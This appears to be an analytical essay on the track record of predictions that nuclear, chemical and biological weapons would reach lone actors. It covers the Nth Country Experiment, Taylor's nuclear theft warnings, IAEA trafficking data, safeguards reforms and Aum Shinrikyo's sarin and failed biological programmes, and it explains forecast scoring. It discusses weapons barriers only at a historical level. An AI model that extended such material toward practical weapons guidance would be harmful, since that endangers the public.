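# The track record of predictions that dangerous technologies would reach lone actors

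## What was predicted, and how to tell whether it came true

Since the 1960s, officials, scientists and commentators have forecast that dangerous technologies would spread from states to small groups and eventually to individuals. These forecasts have covered nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and, more recently, armed drones. Forecasters have nearly always reasoned that as equipment gets cheaper and instructions circulate, one determined person will be able to do what once took a state a large budget and many specialists. A *lone actor* is a person who plans and carries out an attack without direction from an organisation.

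In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), the computer scientist Bill Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put new kinds of abuse within reach of individuals or small groups, who would need neither large facilities nor rare raw materials. He wrote: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." In January 2026 Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, quoted Joy's warning in *The Adolescence of Technology* and applied it to AI. He fears that a capable model could raise a "disturbed loner" to the level of a PhD virologist.

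### Access, use and mass casualties

A forecast of this kind usually predicts that an actor will be able to obtain or make the capability (an *access claim*), that the actor will attack with it (a *use claim*), and that the attack will kill or injure very many people (a *mass-casualty claim*).

Suppose that in 2000 a forecaster writes that by 2010 one person working at home will be able to make a certain poison and will kill thousands with it. In 2008 police arrest a man who made the poison in his garage and posted some to a neighbour, who spent two nights in hospital. The access claim came true two years before the deadline. The use claim also came true, because the man attacked someone with the poison, but the mass-casualty claim failed. The forecaster's admirers and critics can therefore both support their views with accurate quotations from the same forecast.

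Access to a dangerous technology does not automatically lead to its use. Amodei concedes that this is the best objection to the argument: a project that takes months may demand more patience than most disturbed individuals have, and a weapon that may infect its maker has little appeal. Amodei thinks an attack is unlikely as soon as one becomes possible, but still sees a serious risk once millions of people have had the means for a few years. People who want to kill also have simpler tools. Peter Bergen, a national security analyst writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), compares the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting, in which a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people, with the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five and which the FBI attributed to a leading biological weapons researcher.

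Using these weapons does not necessarily cause mass casualties either. When al-Qaeda in Iraq added chlorine to its bombs in 2006 and 2007, the CIA officer who led operations against the bomb makers told Bergen that the victims were dying from the blast, not the chlorine. *WMD Terrorism* (Ackerman and Jacome, 2018) drew on a University of Maryland database of more than 517 cases between 1990 and 2016 in which non-state actors pursued or tried to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It found no unequivocal attack with a weapon of mass destruction among them. The cases do not prove access, because the database counts pursuit as well as possession.

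### Who the forecast is about

Forecasters also conflate different kinds of actor. A *large organisation* has money, territory or staff. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars. The Islamic State at its height ruled and taxed more people than live in New York City. A *small group* is a handful of people with no such resources. An *insider* has a job that gives access to dangerous materials, skills or systems. These categories can overlap. Bruce Ivins, the US Army researcher whom the FBI held solely responsible for the anthrax letters, was both a lone actor and an insider, and a table with a single column for lone actors would group him with amateurs working at home from information they found online.

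Evidence about one kind of actor only sometimes applies to another. If a rich organisation with trained scientists fails at a task, an untrained individual will probably fail at it too. An insider may succeed, because their job can give them what the organisation lacked. For the same reason, an insider's success is weak evidence that outsiders could do it. One clear advantage individuals have over organisations is that few people know enough to give them away. Ackerman and Jacome rank plots by lone actors and very small cells among the hardest to detect.

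Findings about groups may therefore not hold for individuals. Larger organisations are more likely to pursue CBRN weapons, but Ackerman and Pinson (2014) noted in *An Army of One* that earlier scholars had too little data on lone actors to say whether the pattern extends to them. Pinson concluded from the cases that individuals and small cells "hardly demonstrate the behavior of the super-empowered individual of our nightmares" (*CBRN terrorism by non-state actors*, from START, the Maryland research consortium that maintains the database). CTC Sentinel's *Danger Zone*, a review of research on terrorism risk, cites a study of nearly 400 groups active between 1968 and 2008, which found that larger and more experienced groups attacked more often but that their attacks were no deadlier. Extending that finding to individuals would be a stretch. Lone attackers also differ from group members as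 people. In *An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales*, Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall (2024) studied 143 people convicted of extremist offences and found mental health issues significantly more often among lone attackers and pairs than among members of groups.

The categories themselves are unsettled. Bakker and de Roy van Zuijdewijn's *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, a paper from a European research project, is devoted entirely to defining the term. Ackerman and Jacome attribute 18 of the 38 CBRN cases recorded since 2012 to "lone actors and autonomous cells", but this category includes small groups, and the figure doesn't separate out the cases that involved one person. START warns in its *Global CBRN Data Suite and Portal* (2025) against grouping insurgents with terrorists. Insurgent forces have used chemical weapons repeatedly and with growing sophistication over the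 past 40 years, so counting their attacks as terrorism overstates what terrorists can do.

### Three possible barriers

Three things might keep a capability from an individual even after the science is public. The first is *tacit knowledge*, skill that comes from practice or from experienced people, such as riding a bicycle, and that written instructions don't convey. (*Explicit knowledge* is the kind a reader can learn from the page.) The second is *materials*, the physical inputs, some of which are scarce or controlled. The third is *integration*, the work of making separately obtained parts, skills and people function as a whole. Ackerman and Jacome point to a barrier of this sort when they distinguish a harmful agent from a weapon, which also needs a means of delivery. They argue that for non-state actors, delivery often poses problems beyond those of the agent.

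Joy's sentence about knowledge does not allow for any of these barriers. Amodei takes tacit knowledge more seriously, observing that anyone can download a genome but that much of the practical know-how is not online. He worries that an AI model could supply this know-how interactively, the way technical support helps a customer with a broken computer. We can learn which barrier held, and why, only from the historical cases.

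### Scoring a forecast

A forecast needs *resolution criteria*, which are rules set in advance for judging whether it came true. They should specify the actor, the event, the threshold and the date. The choice of threshold can change the result, as the Tokyo attack shows. Ackerman and Jacome put the deaths at 12, Bergen at 13 and Amodei at 14, while Ackerman and Jacome also report more than 1,000 injured. The attack would therefore fulfil a forecast of "an attack with 1,000 casualties" but not one of "an attack with 100 deaths". It would not fulfil either forecast if the criteria specified a lone actor, because a group carried it out.

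A forecast needs a date because nobody can refute a claim that something will happen "sooner or later". In *Framing the Questions*, in a chapter on the risk of nuclear war, Scouras explains that if an event has a constant chance of happening each year, however small, the chance that it will eventually happen approaches 100 percent. Estimates must also be in the same units to be compared, and the expert estimates of nuclear terrorism that Scouras collected are variously per year, per decade and per attempt. A constant yearly probability p converts to a ten-year probability of 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, so 10 percent a year is about 65 percent a decade. Converting a probability per attempt requires an estimate of the number of attempts.

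Many warnings are *conditional forecasts*, which apply only if a stated condition is met. One example is Amodei's general principle that, "without countermeasures", AI will keep lowering the barrier to destruction. If governments and companies do take countermeasures and no attack follows, the forecast remains untested. To tell whether the forecaster prevented a disaster or imagined one, a judge needs separate evidence that the countermeasures stopped somebody.

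Probability estimates usually start from the *base rate*, meaning how often this kind of event has happened in comparable past periods or cases. CBRN attacks have been extremely rare within terrorism as a whole, according to the National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), and chemical cases make up about 76 percent of those on record. The base rate depends heavily on which events are counted. The Maryland database records about 19 cases a year of pursuit or attempted use from 1990 to 2016, but none of unequivocal mass destruction. A real risk of mass destruction could still have produced no such event in those 27 years. If the true chance had been 2 percent a year, the probability of seeing none would have been 58 percent; at 10 percent a year, it would have been 6 percent. The record is therefore strong evidence against the highest estimates but barely helps in choosing among the low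 ones. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, argue that estimates of nuclear terrorism vary so wildly because there are so few past cases to draw on.

Weather forecasters worked out how to grade probabilities. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would not tempt the forecaster to say anything other than what the forecaster believed. For events that either happen or do not, the modern version of the *Brier score* is

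Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and n is the number of forecasts. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier added up the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so the original scale runs from 0 to 2.) For an attack that never came:

- A forecaster who said 80 percent scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.
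- A forecaster who said 10 percent scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01.

Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. If they believe the chance is q but announce p, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and so best, when p equals q. Brier's example covers ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. Someone with no skill, who knew only the base rate and said 30 percent every time, would score 0.21 on the modern scale. The actual forecasts scored 0.095, and the difference measures the forecaster's skill.

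Brier could check 85 rain forecasts, but a forecaster of catastrophic terrorism may get only one result in a decade, and a single score can mislead. If one expert puts the chance of an attack in the next ten years at 50 percent, another puts it at 1 percent, and no attack happens, their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.0001, which makes the second expert look far better. But the first gave a decade without an attack a 50 percent chance and the second gave it 99 percent, so the outcome favours the second by only about two to one. It takes several such decades, or many related forecasts, to tell which expert is the better judge.

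### What the record leaves out

Any collection of past predictions will contain more alarming forecasts than reassuring ones. Warnings attract news coverage and often accompany proposals that need publicity, while scientists who expect nothing to happen rarely announce it. Alarming figures are then repeated more often. Scouras describes a 2005 survey by the office of US Senator Richard Lugar, in which experts estimated the chance of a nuclear explosion within ten years. Their answers ran from 0 to 100 percent. Lugar's office highlighted the average, 29 percent, and later writers cited the survey almost without criticism. Some of the alarming material contains no forecast. In *A review of the question of WMD terrorism*, Leitenberg (2019) criticises the US Department of Homeland Security's planning scenarios of anthrax, plague and smallpox attacks on several cities as greatly exaggerated. Readers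 may easily remember such scenarios as predictions, but they describe what officials should prepare for and give no probability, so they can't be scored for accuracy.

This bias can mislead in either direction. Readers who take the volume of warnings for a consensus will overrate the danger, while those who count failed warnings will underrate the people who gave them, because the count leaves out failed reassurances. For example, Bergen recounts in CTC Sentinel that the attacks of 11 September 2001 surprised senior US officials, although the CIA had warned them for months. Few of those officials had published a forecast that al-Qaeda posed no great threat, so there are few such forecasts to mark wrong.

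The record of events is also incomplete. Brookings' *Countering Terrorism* (2016) compares public information about terrorism to the tip of an iceberg, because the public sees the attacks that took place but seldom the attempts that authorities thwarted. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, collected 176 failed or foiled plots against American targets over 25 years and found that ordinary law enforcement stopped most of them. Hegghammer and Ketchley (2023), in *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, compared jihadist plots and completed attacks in Europe and concluded that common research designs can give different results depending on whether researchers count plots or attacks. Correcting for the strength of a country's security services did not remove the problem.

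Including foiled plots creates another problem, because officials have reason to exaggerate them. Dahl reports that organisations that follow US terrorism prosecutions think the government has exaggerated its successes. The sociologist Charles Kurzman said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Terrorism in America* that police take part in a large share of failed plots almost from the start. Such a plot shows what a suspect wanted to do but very little about what the suspect could have done alone, so it helps test a claim about use but not one about access.

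Secrecy can also delay the evidence for decades. Scouras notes that perhaps the most serious nuclear close call of the Cold War, aboard a Soviet submarine during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, became public only in 2002. This is least a problem for mass-casualty claims, since no government could easily hide an attack that killed thousands, but the cause of a disaster can stay in dispute. Ackerman and Jacome list the 1984 gas leak at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed several thousand people, as a possible act of sabotage.

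## The home-made atomic bomb, 1964 to the present

The earliest forecasts about home-made nuclear weapons concerned governments. When France tested a bomb in 1960 and became the fourth nuclear power, American analysts began to write about the "Nth country problem", the possibility that an unknown number of other countries would follow. President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, about twice as many as exist now. The spread of the bomb depended largely on how far secrecy was holding other countries back, since a government that could work out a design from published physics would not need spies.

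### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, began testing whether physicists could design one without classified information. It asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a "credible" nuclear weapon for an imaginary small country. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use only unclassified publications and unclassified technical help, including the laboratory's computers. The experiment did not consider terrorists or individuals, and the weapon had to be powerful enough to change a small nation's standing abroad.

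The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington institute that publishes declassified government records, reports that the laboratory's managers isolated the physicists from the rest of the staff and made them communicate with the supervising committee only in writing. In person, a committee member's expression might have told them that they were on the right track. American law treats nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment somebody creates it, so the physicists needed security clearances even to work with their own ideas. They thought they had an advantage over the scientists of the wartime Manhattan Project because they knew that a bomb was possible and could read research published since 1945. The laboratory had planned for the work to take one year, but it took three. In April 1967 the physicists put their final design through a hypothetical test.

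Opinions differ on whether the bomb would have worked. Dobson recalled decades later that James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the project's report, told the pair that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Two scientists formally critiqued the design for Livermore and were more doubtful. Their calculations, which used computer codes that the young physicists did not have, gave different figures. In a passage that the censors left in, they called confidence in the expected yield unwarranted.

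The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) bases an objection on that critique in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*. He found nobody in the 1967 report, apart from the physicists themselves, who thought the design would perform as expected. He concluded that citing the experiment as evidence that nuclear weapons are easy to design is unwarranted and may mislead readers. He suspected that three new PhDs lacked the necessary range of skills, but allowed that more experienced physicists might have succeeded.

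The documents released in 2025 weaken one part of this objection. Introducing a briefing for officials after the experiment, Frank said it was unclassified that the physicists had used only open sources and that they had succeeded. A State Department notice of a forthcoming briefing also credited them with "a workable nuclear weapons design". So people other than the designers called the project a success at the time. But the official who wrote the notice had learned of the result from a briefing, and outsiders still cannot check the verdict because government reviewers have cut the technical grounds for it from both reports on the experiment.

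Frank also described limits that most retellings omit. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, he suggested not, because the laboratory selected its postdoctoral staff strictly and these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He was sceptical of the popular belief that the secret of the bomb could pass to another country on a few sheets of paper. Stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, he said, but most technical people thought that understanding was much harder to transfer. Frank was making the argument from tacit knowledge about an experiment that later writers have used to show that published information is enough.

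Wellerstein's simplest point is that after a bomb has been designed on paper, somebody still has to produce the nuclear material, make the parts and assemble them without being killed. The project's own appendix on costs, written by C. R. Henry, supports him. Henry assumed laboratories, factories and a bunker for tests, and identified producing plutonium as the major expense. He estimated that a typical plutonium complex would cost $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, and need a staff of several hundred. A small government might have found the money and the people, but an individual could not.

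### Taylor's forecast

Theodore Taylor shifted the fear towards individuals. He had designed bombs at the Los Alamos laboratory, where colleagues considered him outstanding, but by the mid-1960s he had turned against the work. The writer John McPhee toured nuclear installations with him and profiled him in *The New Yorker* in December 1973. The profile became a book, *The Curve of Binding Energy*, in 1974. The Princeton physicist Harold Feiveson, a friend of Taylor's who later worked with him, credited the book with raising the threat of nuclear terrorism in public for the first time (Feiveson 2005, *In Memoriam*).

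McPhee reported that experts disagreed about how few people could make a bomb. Some physicists with weapons experience thought that one person could do it alone, using material stolen from private industry. This claim about a lone actor's access holds only if the theft succeeds. *Terror predictions*, a compilation of such forecasts by the political scientist John Mueller (2012), quotes Taylor as saying that nobody could any longer stop people from making "a few bombs, here and there, now and then". Taylor continued: "In another ten or fifteen years, it will be too late."

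The fifteen-year deadline, counted from 1974, passed in 1989. It is hard to score because it is unclear from the quotation what would then be too late. Taylor presumably meant that weapons material would have spread too widely for anyone to control. He expected nuclear power to multiply the world's stock hundreds of times over. The remark about a few bombs is much easier to judge. Half a century later, no non-state actor is known to have built a nuclear explosive.

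One of the unnamed professionals McPhee quotes went further and gave a rate, making the forecast more precise than most in this field. This person said society should expect a nuclear explosion to "kill a lot of people" once every four or five years. No such explosion occurred between 1974 and 2026. If they had come at random, at an average of one every five years, the chance of seeing none in that period would have been about 1 in 33,000.

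McPhee said openly that Taylor was in a minority. Most people in the nuclear field thought that almost nobody could make a bomb without repeating the Manhattan Project. Their prediction has held so far, but not necessarily for the reason they gave. If nobody outside a government has obtained enough material to try, the difficulty of the later steps remains untested.

Taylor's own skill may have misled him about those steps. The physicist Freeman Dyson, quoted in an obituary from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, said Taylor had understood that one could design bombs "freehand". Perhaps Taylor could, but he had built up his tacit knowledge over years among other weapons designers, and experts find it hard to remember what a task was like before they could do it. The Livermore physicists were able and were paid by a weapons laboratory, yet they needed three years to reach a result that their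 reviewers doubted.

Taylor and the lawyer Mason Willrich made the policy case for guarding nuclear material in *Nuclear Theft: Risks and Safeguards* (1974), written for the Ford Foundation's Energy Policy Project. They warned that stolen material could let a small group threaten many people's lives and a nation's social order. Taylor argued that terrorists could be satisfied with a much weaker explosion than an army would want, so the Livermore standard of military significance was the wrong test for them. The book called for protecting the material before a growing nuclear industry sent much more of it through private plants and along public roads.

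Two years later John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, made headlines with a student paper on designing an atomic bomb, though he built nothing. Wellerstein notes that critics raised the same objection to Livermore's work and to the home-made designs of Phillips and Dimitri Rotow, another amateur of the 1970s: without tests, a designer has little reason to trust the design. The American and Soviet governments had learned to trust theirs through thousands of test explosions. Still, Phillips's fame is fair evidence that a good deal of explicit knowledge had reached undergraduates by 1976, and Taylor's forecast was right on this point.

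### Why the material was the barrier

A nuclear explosive needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, fissile materials that don't occur naturally in usable form. Uranium-235, the isotope needed, makes up less than one percent of mined uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest, so separating it takes a large industrial plant. Plutonium is made in nuclear reactors and must then be extracted from intensely radioactive spent fuel. Governments have used thousands of workers and large budgets to produce these materials. William Burr (2003), writing about states in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, called access to fissile material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

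Information about nuclear weapons spreads more easily than the fissile material needed to build them. Thousands of people can read the same physics paper, and each copy costs almost nothing. Fissile material is a physical stock that its owners can lock up and count, and any theft reduces it. Cheaper computers and better libraries did not make it easier to obtain. An individual or small group can't realistically make the material, so they would have to steal or buy it, which would require help from inside a state's nuclear system or a serious failure of its guards. Aum Shinrikyo was wealthy and its leaders were interested in nuclear weapons, but it never acquired one.

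Selden, who had helped design the Livermore weapon, still thought in 2003 that terrorists could make a bomb, but he said they would have to be "really technically savvy and have a lot of resources". That describes a large organisation better than a lone actor.

The barrier depends on the governments that maintain it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which publishes an index of nuclear security, reports that Russia and the United States hold 79 percent of the world's weapons-usable material and that security conditions in both have deteriorated sharply (NTI, 2026). Stocks are growing in some other countries, especially those that separate plutonium from spent fuel, although the global total of highly enriched uranium is slowly shrinking.

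NTI (2026) reports in a companion article that insiders have played a part in nearly all documented cases of nuclear theft or sabotage, yet only 26 of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities require employees to report suspicious activity. In 2014 a saboteur at the Doel power station in Belgium forced a reactor to shut down and caused about €30 million of damage. After seven years, investigators had established that the saboteur was an insider, but they lacked the evidence to prosecute any particular person. The saboteur may well have been a lone actor, but one whose job gave access that a stranger could not have gained from public information.

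### Thefts and seizures on record

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civilian nuclear energy, keeps a database of radioactive material that has left official control. Its 145 participating states reported 4,626 incidents from 1993 through 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). The agency judges that 359 of these, nearly 8 percent or about 11 a year, were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. It could not determine intent in another 24 percent, and most of the rest involved careless disposal, mistaken shipment or lost equipment.

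Most of these incidents have little bearing on the risk of a home-made bomb. Only 14 percent of all the incidents involved nuclear material, a category that includes ordinary uranium as well as weapons-usable material. Most of the lost and stolen items were radioactive sources from hospitals, factories and laboratories, which can injure people and contaminate a building but cannot produce a nuclear explosion.

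Nuclear Engineering International counts 730 thefts and attempted thefts in the database, more than half of them during authorised transport. In over 59 percent of the transport cases, nobody has recovered the material. Few of the thieves seem to have wanted the material for its radioactivity, since the agency has confirmed a link to trafficking in only about 4 percent of thefts.

Traffickers have mostly been opportunists with poor planning, few resources and little technical skill, and they have mainly wanted money. Some tried to sell harmless substances as radioactive ones. When police seized material that might have been usable in a weapon, the amounts were usually tiny, and the last of the few large seizures was in 1994. Over the past decade, however, states have reported a few cases involving better organised traffickers with criminal records in the trade.

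Reporting is voluntary, so the annual totals depend on what states choose to report and when. IAEA (2025) recorded 147 incidents for 2024, three of them probably linked to trafficking or malicious use. The total rose to 236 in 2025, but Nuclear Engineering International attributes the increase to states reporting older incidents late. Only 34 states reported anything that year.

The database also has a bias that better reporting would not fix, because successful sales go undetected and only failed ones lead to seizures. The IAEA says that nobody knows how many sales have succeeded. The absence of a large seizure since 1994 could therefore mean that the trade has largely stopped or that traffickers have become better at avoiding detection. The absence of any nuclear attack makes the first explanation more likely, though a buyer could have hidden nuclear material or been unable to use it.

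### The safeguards after 1973

Taylor warned that nuclear material was easy to steal, governments tightened their safeguards, and the thefts did not happen. His defenders reasonably argue that his forecast applied only if safeguards stayed weak, and that his warning helped to strengthen them. Later forecasters, including Graham Allison, stated such conditions explicitly.

Taylor thought it was too late to prevent a few home-made bombs, so better safeguards cannot explain why none appeared. They could explain only why the worse situation he feared for the 1980s did not arrive.

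*AEC Experience Applying Strengthened Physical Protection Requirements* records that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published stronger rules for protecting weapons-usable material on 6 November 1973. McPhee's profile appeared the next month and both books came out in 1974, so their publication could not have prompted the rules. Other critics were already at work, including Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which issued a critical report the day after the new rules. The GAO found that only 95 of the roughly 600 organisations with permission to hold special nuclear material had to comply with the AEC's protection requirements. The others held small amounts or material that the AEC considered less important. The AEC may well have known the report's findings in advance.

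Tamplin and Cochran (1976), two scientists at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, gave Congress a different account in *NRDC Statement Before the Subcommittee on Energy and the Environment*. They said the AEC had changed its rules in 1974 in response to Willrich and Taylor's book, two GAO reports and an internal AEC study by David Rosenbaum. Yet by their own description, Rosenbaum's study came out after the change and criticised the new rules as inadequate. A second round of revision in 1974 could reconcile the accounts, and drafts may have circulated early. Taylor may also have had influence in private, since he often advised on safeguards before he was famous. But the rules came out before his published warnings, so those warnings cannot have caused them.

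Much more changed after 1974, and Taylor's publicity could have helped. Congress abolished the AEC that year, transferred regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and ordered it to carry out a year-long study of safeguards. In March 1976 the NRC and the government's energy research agency created a joint ERDA-NRC task force to improve protection at fuel plants with significant amounts of weapons-usable material. By July 1979 the NRC had a broader Safeguards Upgrade Rule. Several people contributed to these reforms. The Committee to Bridge the Gap's *In Memoriam* (2007), an anti-nuclear campaign group's tribute to Taylor and two other allies, credits Paul Leventhal, then a Senate staff member, with helping to push through the law that broke up the AEC. It also credits him with a long campaign that won rules to minimise the use of weapons-grade uranium in research reactors.

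Security was still poor in the mid-1970s, even after the first reforms, so those years provide a rough natural test of whether safeguards were what stopped capable thieves. Tamplin and Cochran quoted a January 1976 memorandum in which the head of the NRC's safeguards division wrote that some or even many plants might not be protected against a single dishonest employee or three outsiders. They also listed 99 threats and acts of violence against licensed American nuclear facilities between 1969 and 1975. These were low-level incidents, and none led to a known theft of bomb material.

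In *Cornerback Security* (1981), the journalist Ron Wolf found only one certain American case of nuclear theft by then. In 1979 a temporary employee at a General Electric fuel plant in North Carolina took some slightly enriched uranium, which is reactor fuel and unsuitable for a bomb, and demanded $100,000 for its return. He went to prison for extortion. A security official boasted to Wolf that the weapons plants' defence was "unbeaten, untied and unscored upon". L. D. Y. Ong, a policy analyst at the NRC, suspected that few serious opponents had ever tested it. We would expect a clean record in either case, so the record cannot show whether the defence was strong or had rarely been tested.

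American rules also did not protect material in other countries. The Soviet Union guarded its huge stocks for its own reasons, and the American-funded Nunn-Lugar programme to secure them began only in the 1990s. If terrorists had been determined and able to exploit weak security anywhere, tighter American rules would not have been enough to stop them.

Taylor's broader campaign may have mattered more than his influence on guards and fences. Feiveson recalls that after McPhee's profile Taylor joined a Princeton study of the American breeder reactor programme, which planned reactors that would make more plutonium than they used. The group concluded that the programme was uneconomic and dangerous. President Jimmy Carter deferred commercial plutonium separation indefinitely in 1977, and Congress stopped funding the main breeder project in 1983. American industry therefore never acquired the large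 stocks of plutonium on which Taylor's forecast depended. He had argued for that outcome, but India's 1974 nuclear test and the rising cost of the breeder also counted against the plans, and nobody can say how much he contributed.

American safeguards are now weakening. In NTI's 2026 index, the United States had the largest fall in score that the index has ever recorded for any country or area, mainly because the NRC is becoming less independent. If thefts of weapons-usable material rose under weaker regulation, that would be better evidence than anything from the 1970s that the safeguards had been stopping would-be thieves.

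## Aum Shinrikyo and the expected wave of chemical attacks

Aum Shinrikyo got no further with nuclear weapons than buying land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium. Between 1990 and 1995, the cult tried to make both chemical and biological weapons, under the same leaders and with the same money, and attacked people with both. Its two main chemical attacks killed 22 people and injured thousands, while its biological attacks apparently harmed nobody. Such close comparisons are rare in the history of terrorism, and this one helps to separate the difficulty of a technology from the wealth and determination of the people attempting it.

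### The cult and its attacks

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist born Chizuo Matsumoto, opened a yoga school in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts the cult's membership in Japan at about 4,000 in 1989 and 10,000 in 1995. Another 30,000 people followed Asahara in Russia and elsewhere, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*. Estimates of the cult's assets range from $300 million to more than $1 billion. Asahara's closest aides included doctors, lawyers and scientists from Japan's top universities.

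The cult killed individual enemies before it tried to kill crowds. In 1989 members murdered a lawyer who opposed it, along with his wife and baby son. The next year the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won almost no votes. Bleek thinks this defeat led its leaders to stop preparing to survive the apocalypse and start trying to cause it. Although Aum was a large organisation, only about a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks. Ordinary followers staffed the production buildings, often without knowing what they were helping to make.

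In March 1994, Aum Shinrikyo members tried to kill the leader of a rival religious sect with sarin, but the dispersal failed and contaminated the attackers (Zanders, 1999, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*). On 27 June they released sarin in a residential part of the city of Matsumoto, targeting three judges who were likely to rule against the cult in a land dispute. The judges survived, but the attack killed eight people and injured 140, according to trial records cited in *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, a summary by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency.

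On 20 March 1995, five Aum members released sarin on five rush-hour trains heading for Tokyo's government district. Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* (2026) gives the current toll as 14 dead and more than 6,000 injured. Older accounts give lower figures partly because the fourteenth victim died in 2020, after years of severe after-effects. Injury counts differ because they measure different things. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's figure for Tokyo, more than 5,800, covers only people paid under a law to compensate the cult's victims. For Matsumoto, Zanders reported 600 injured, over four times the number in the trial records.

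The attack killed few people for a nerve agent release on a crowded underground railway. Marie Isabelle Chevrier, a political scientist, recalled in *The Aftermath of Aum Shinrikyo* that she did not at first believe the news because "not enough people are dead". She later learned that the agent was of poor quality and the attackers had dispersed it badly. Tucker judged in *Toxic Terror*, a collection of case studies, that a conventional bomb would probably have killed more people.

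The cult's biological attacks all failed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which published Bleek's analysis, counts six biological attacks and 12 chemical ones. In 1990 the cult sprayed what it hoped was botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and other targets. In 1993 it released what it hoped was anthrax in Tokyo. Nobody fell ill, not even members who had accidentally exposed themselves. One man fell into a vat during production and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. The authorities did not notice the 1990 releases. In 1993 neighbours complained of a foul smell, and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

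| Stage | Biological programme | Chemical programme |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining an agent | Probably failed for both main agents | Succeeded |
| Production | Failed | Succeeded, but with agent of poor quality in Tokyo |
| Dispersal | Failed | Failed in March 1994; worked partially in Matsumoto and Tokyo |

Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained a harmful form of either bacterium. That alone would explain the failure, but he argues that the cult would probably have failed at later stages anyway. A forecaster who considers only whether terrorists can obtain a pathogen therefore leaves out most of the work needed for an attack.

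According to a former senior member, Asahara decided that American officials had deliberately exaggerated the danger of biological terrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time on it.

### Why chemistry went better than biology

Most of what outsiders know about the biological programme comes from a study led by Richard Danzig, who was US Navy secretary under President Bill Clinton. Danzig told VICE that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 people were debating in the abstract whether terrorists could build weapons of mass destruction, although one group had already tried. He asked the Japanese government for access to the group's imprisoned members, and in 2008 he interviewed several of them, including some on death row. Japanese investigators had apparently never questioned them in detail about biology, because only the chemical programme had hurt people. The Center for a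 New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the results in July 2011. The second edition of *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) added new analysis.

Danzig and his co-authors concluded that chemical weapons are probably more accessible than biological ones to terrorists who want to kill many people. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig's explanation when he presented the study. For biological weapons, he said, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas in chemistry "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". Seiichi Endo, who ran Aum's biological work, had studied virology and had little experience with bacteria. The chemists could also buy equipment and materials on the open market. At that time Japan did little to restrict the materials, and its law did not specifically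 ban the manufacture of poison gas.

The condition in Danzig's second remark matters because someone without training might not be able to follow the recipe. Even Aum's trained chemists struggled to work on a larger scale. The cult built a plant to produce sarin in nearly military quantities, and in the autumn of 1994 it tried unsuccessfully to recruit Russian chemical weapons engineers to restart it. Many of its own scientists were young and inexperienced. Chemistry may have required less hands-on skill than biology, but it still required some.

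The two programmes also had different scientists, though they shared leaders and money, so some of the gap between their results may reflect Endo's abilities rather than the nature of biology. Danzig and colleagues call the reasons for the gap complex. Endo, who knew most about the failure, refused to talk to them. Those who did talk were recalling events from 15 or more years earlier, and one gave a production figure so high that Bleek advised treating it sceptically.

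Bleek, who had worked on the early part of the study, cautioned that the cult's bungling explains about as much of the failure as the inherent difficulty of biological weapons does, so a more competent group might do better. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) reached a similar view of the nuclear and chemical programmes, which they thought fantasy, ideological constraints and a capricious leader had held back despite the cult's wealth. Its members were also interested in earthquake machines and plasma guns. If the cult's own flaws were the main problem, we could infer little from its failure about what a sensible microbiologist could do.

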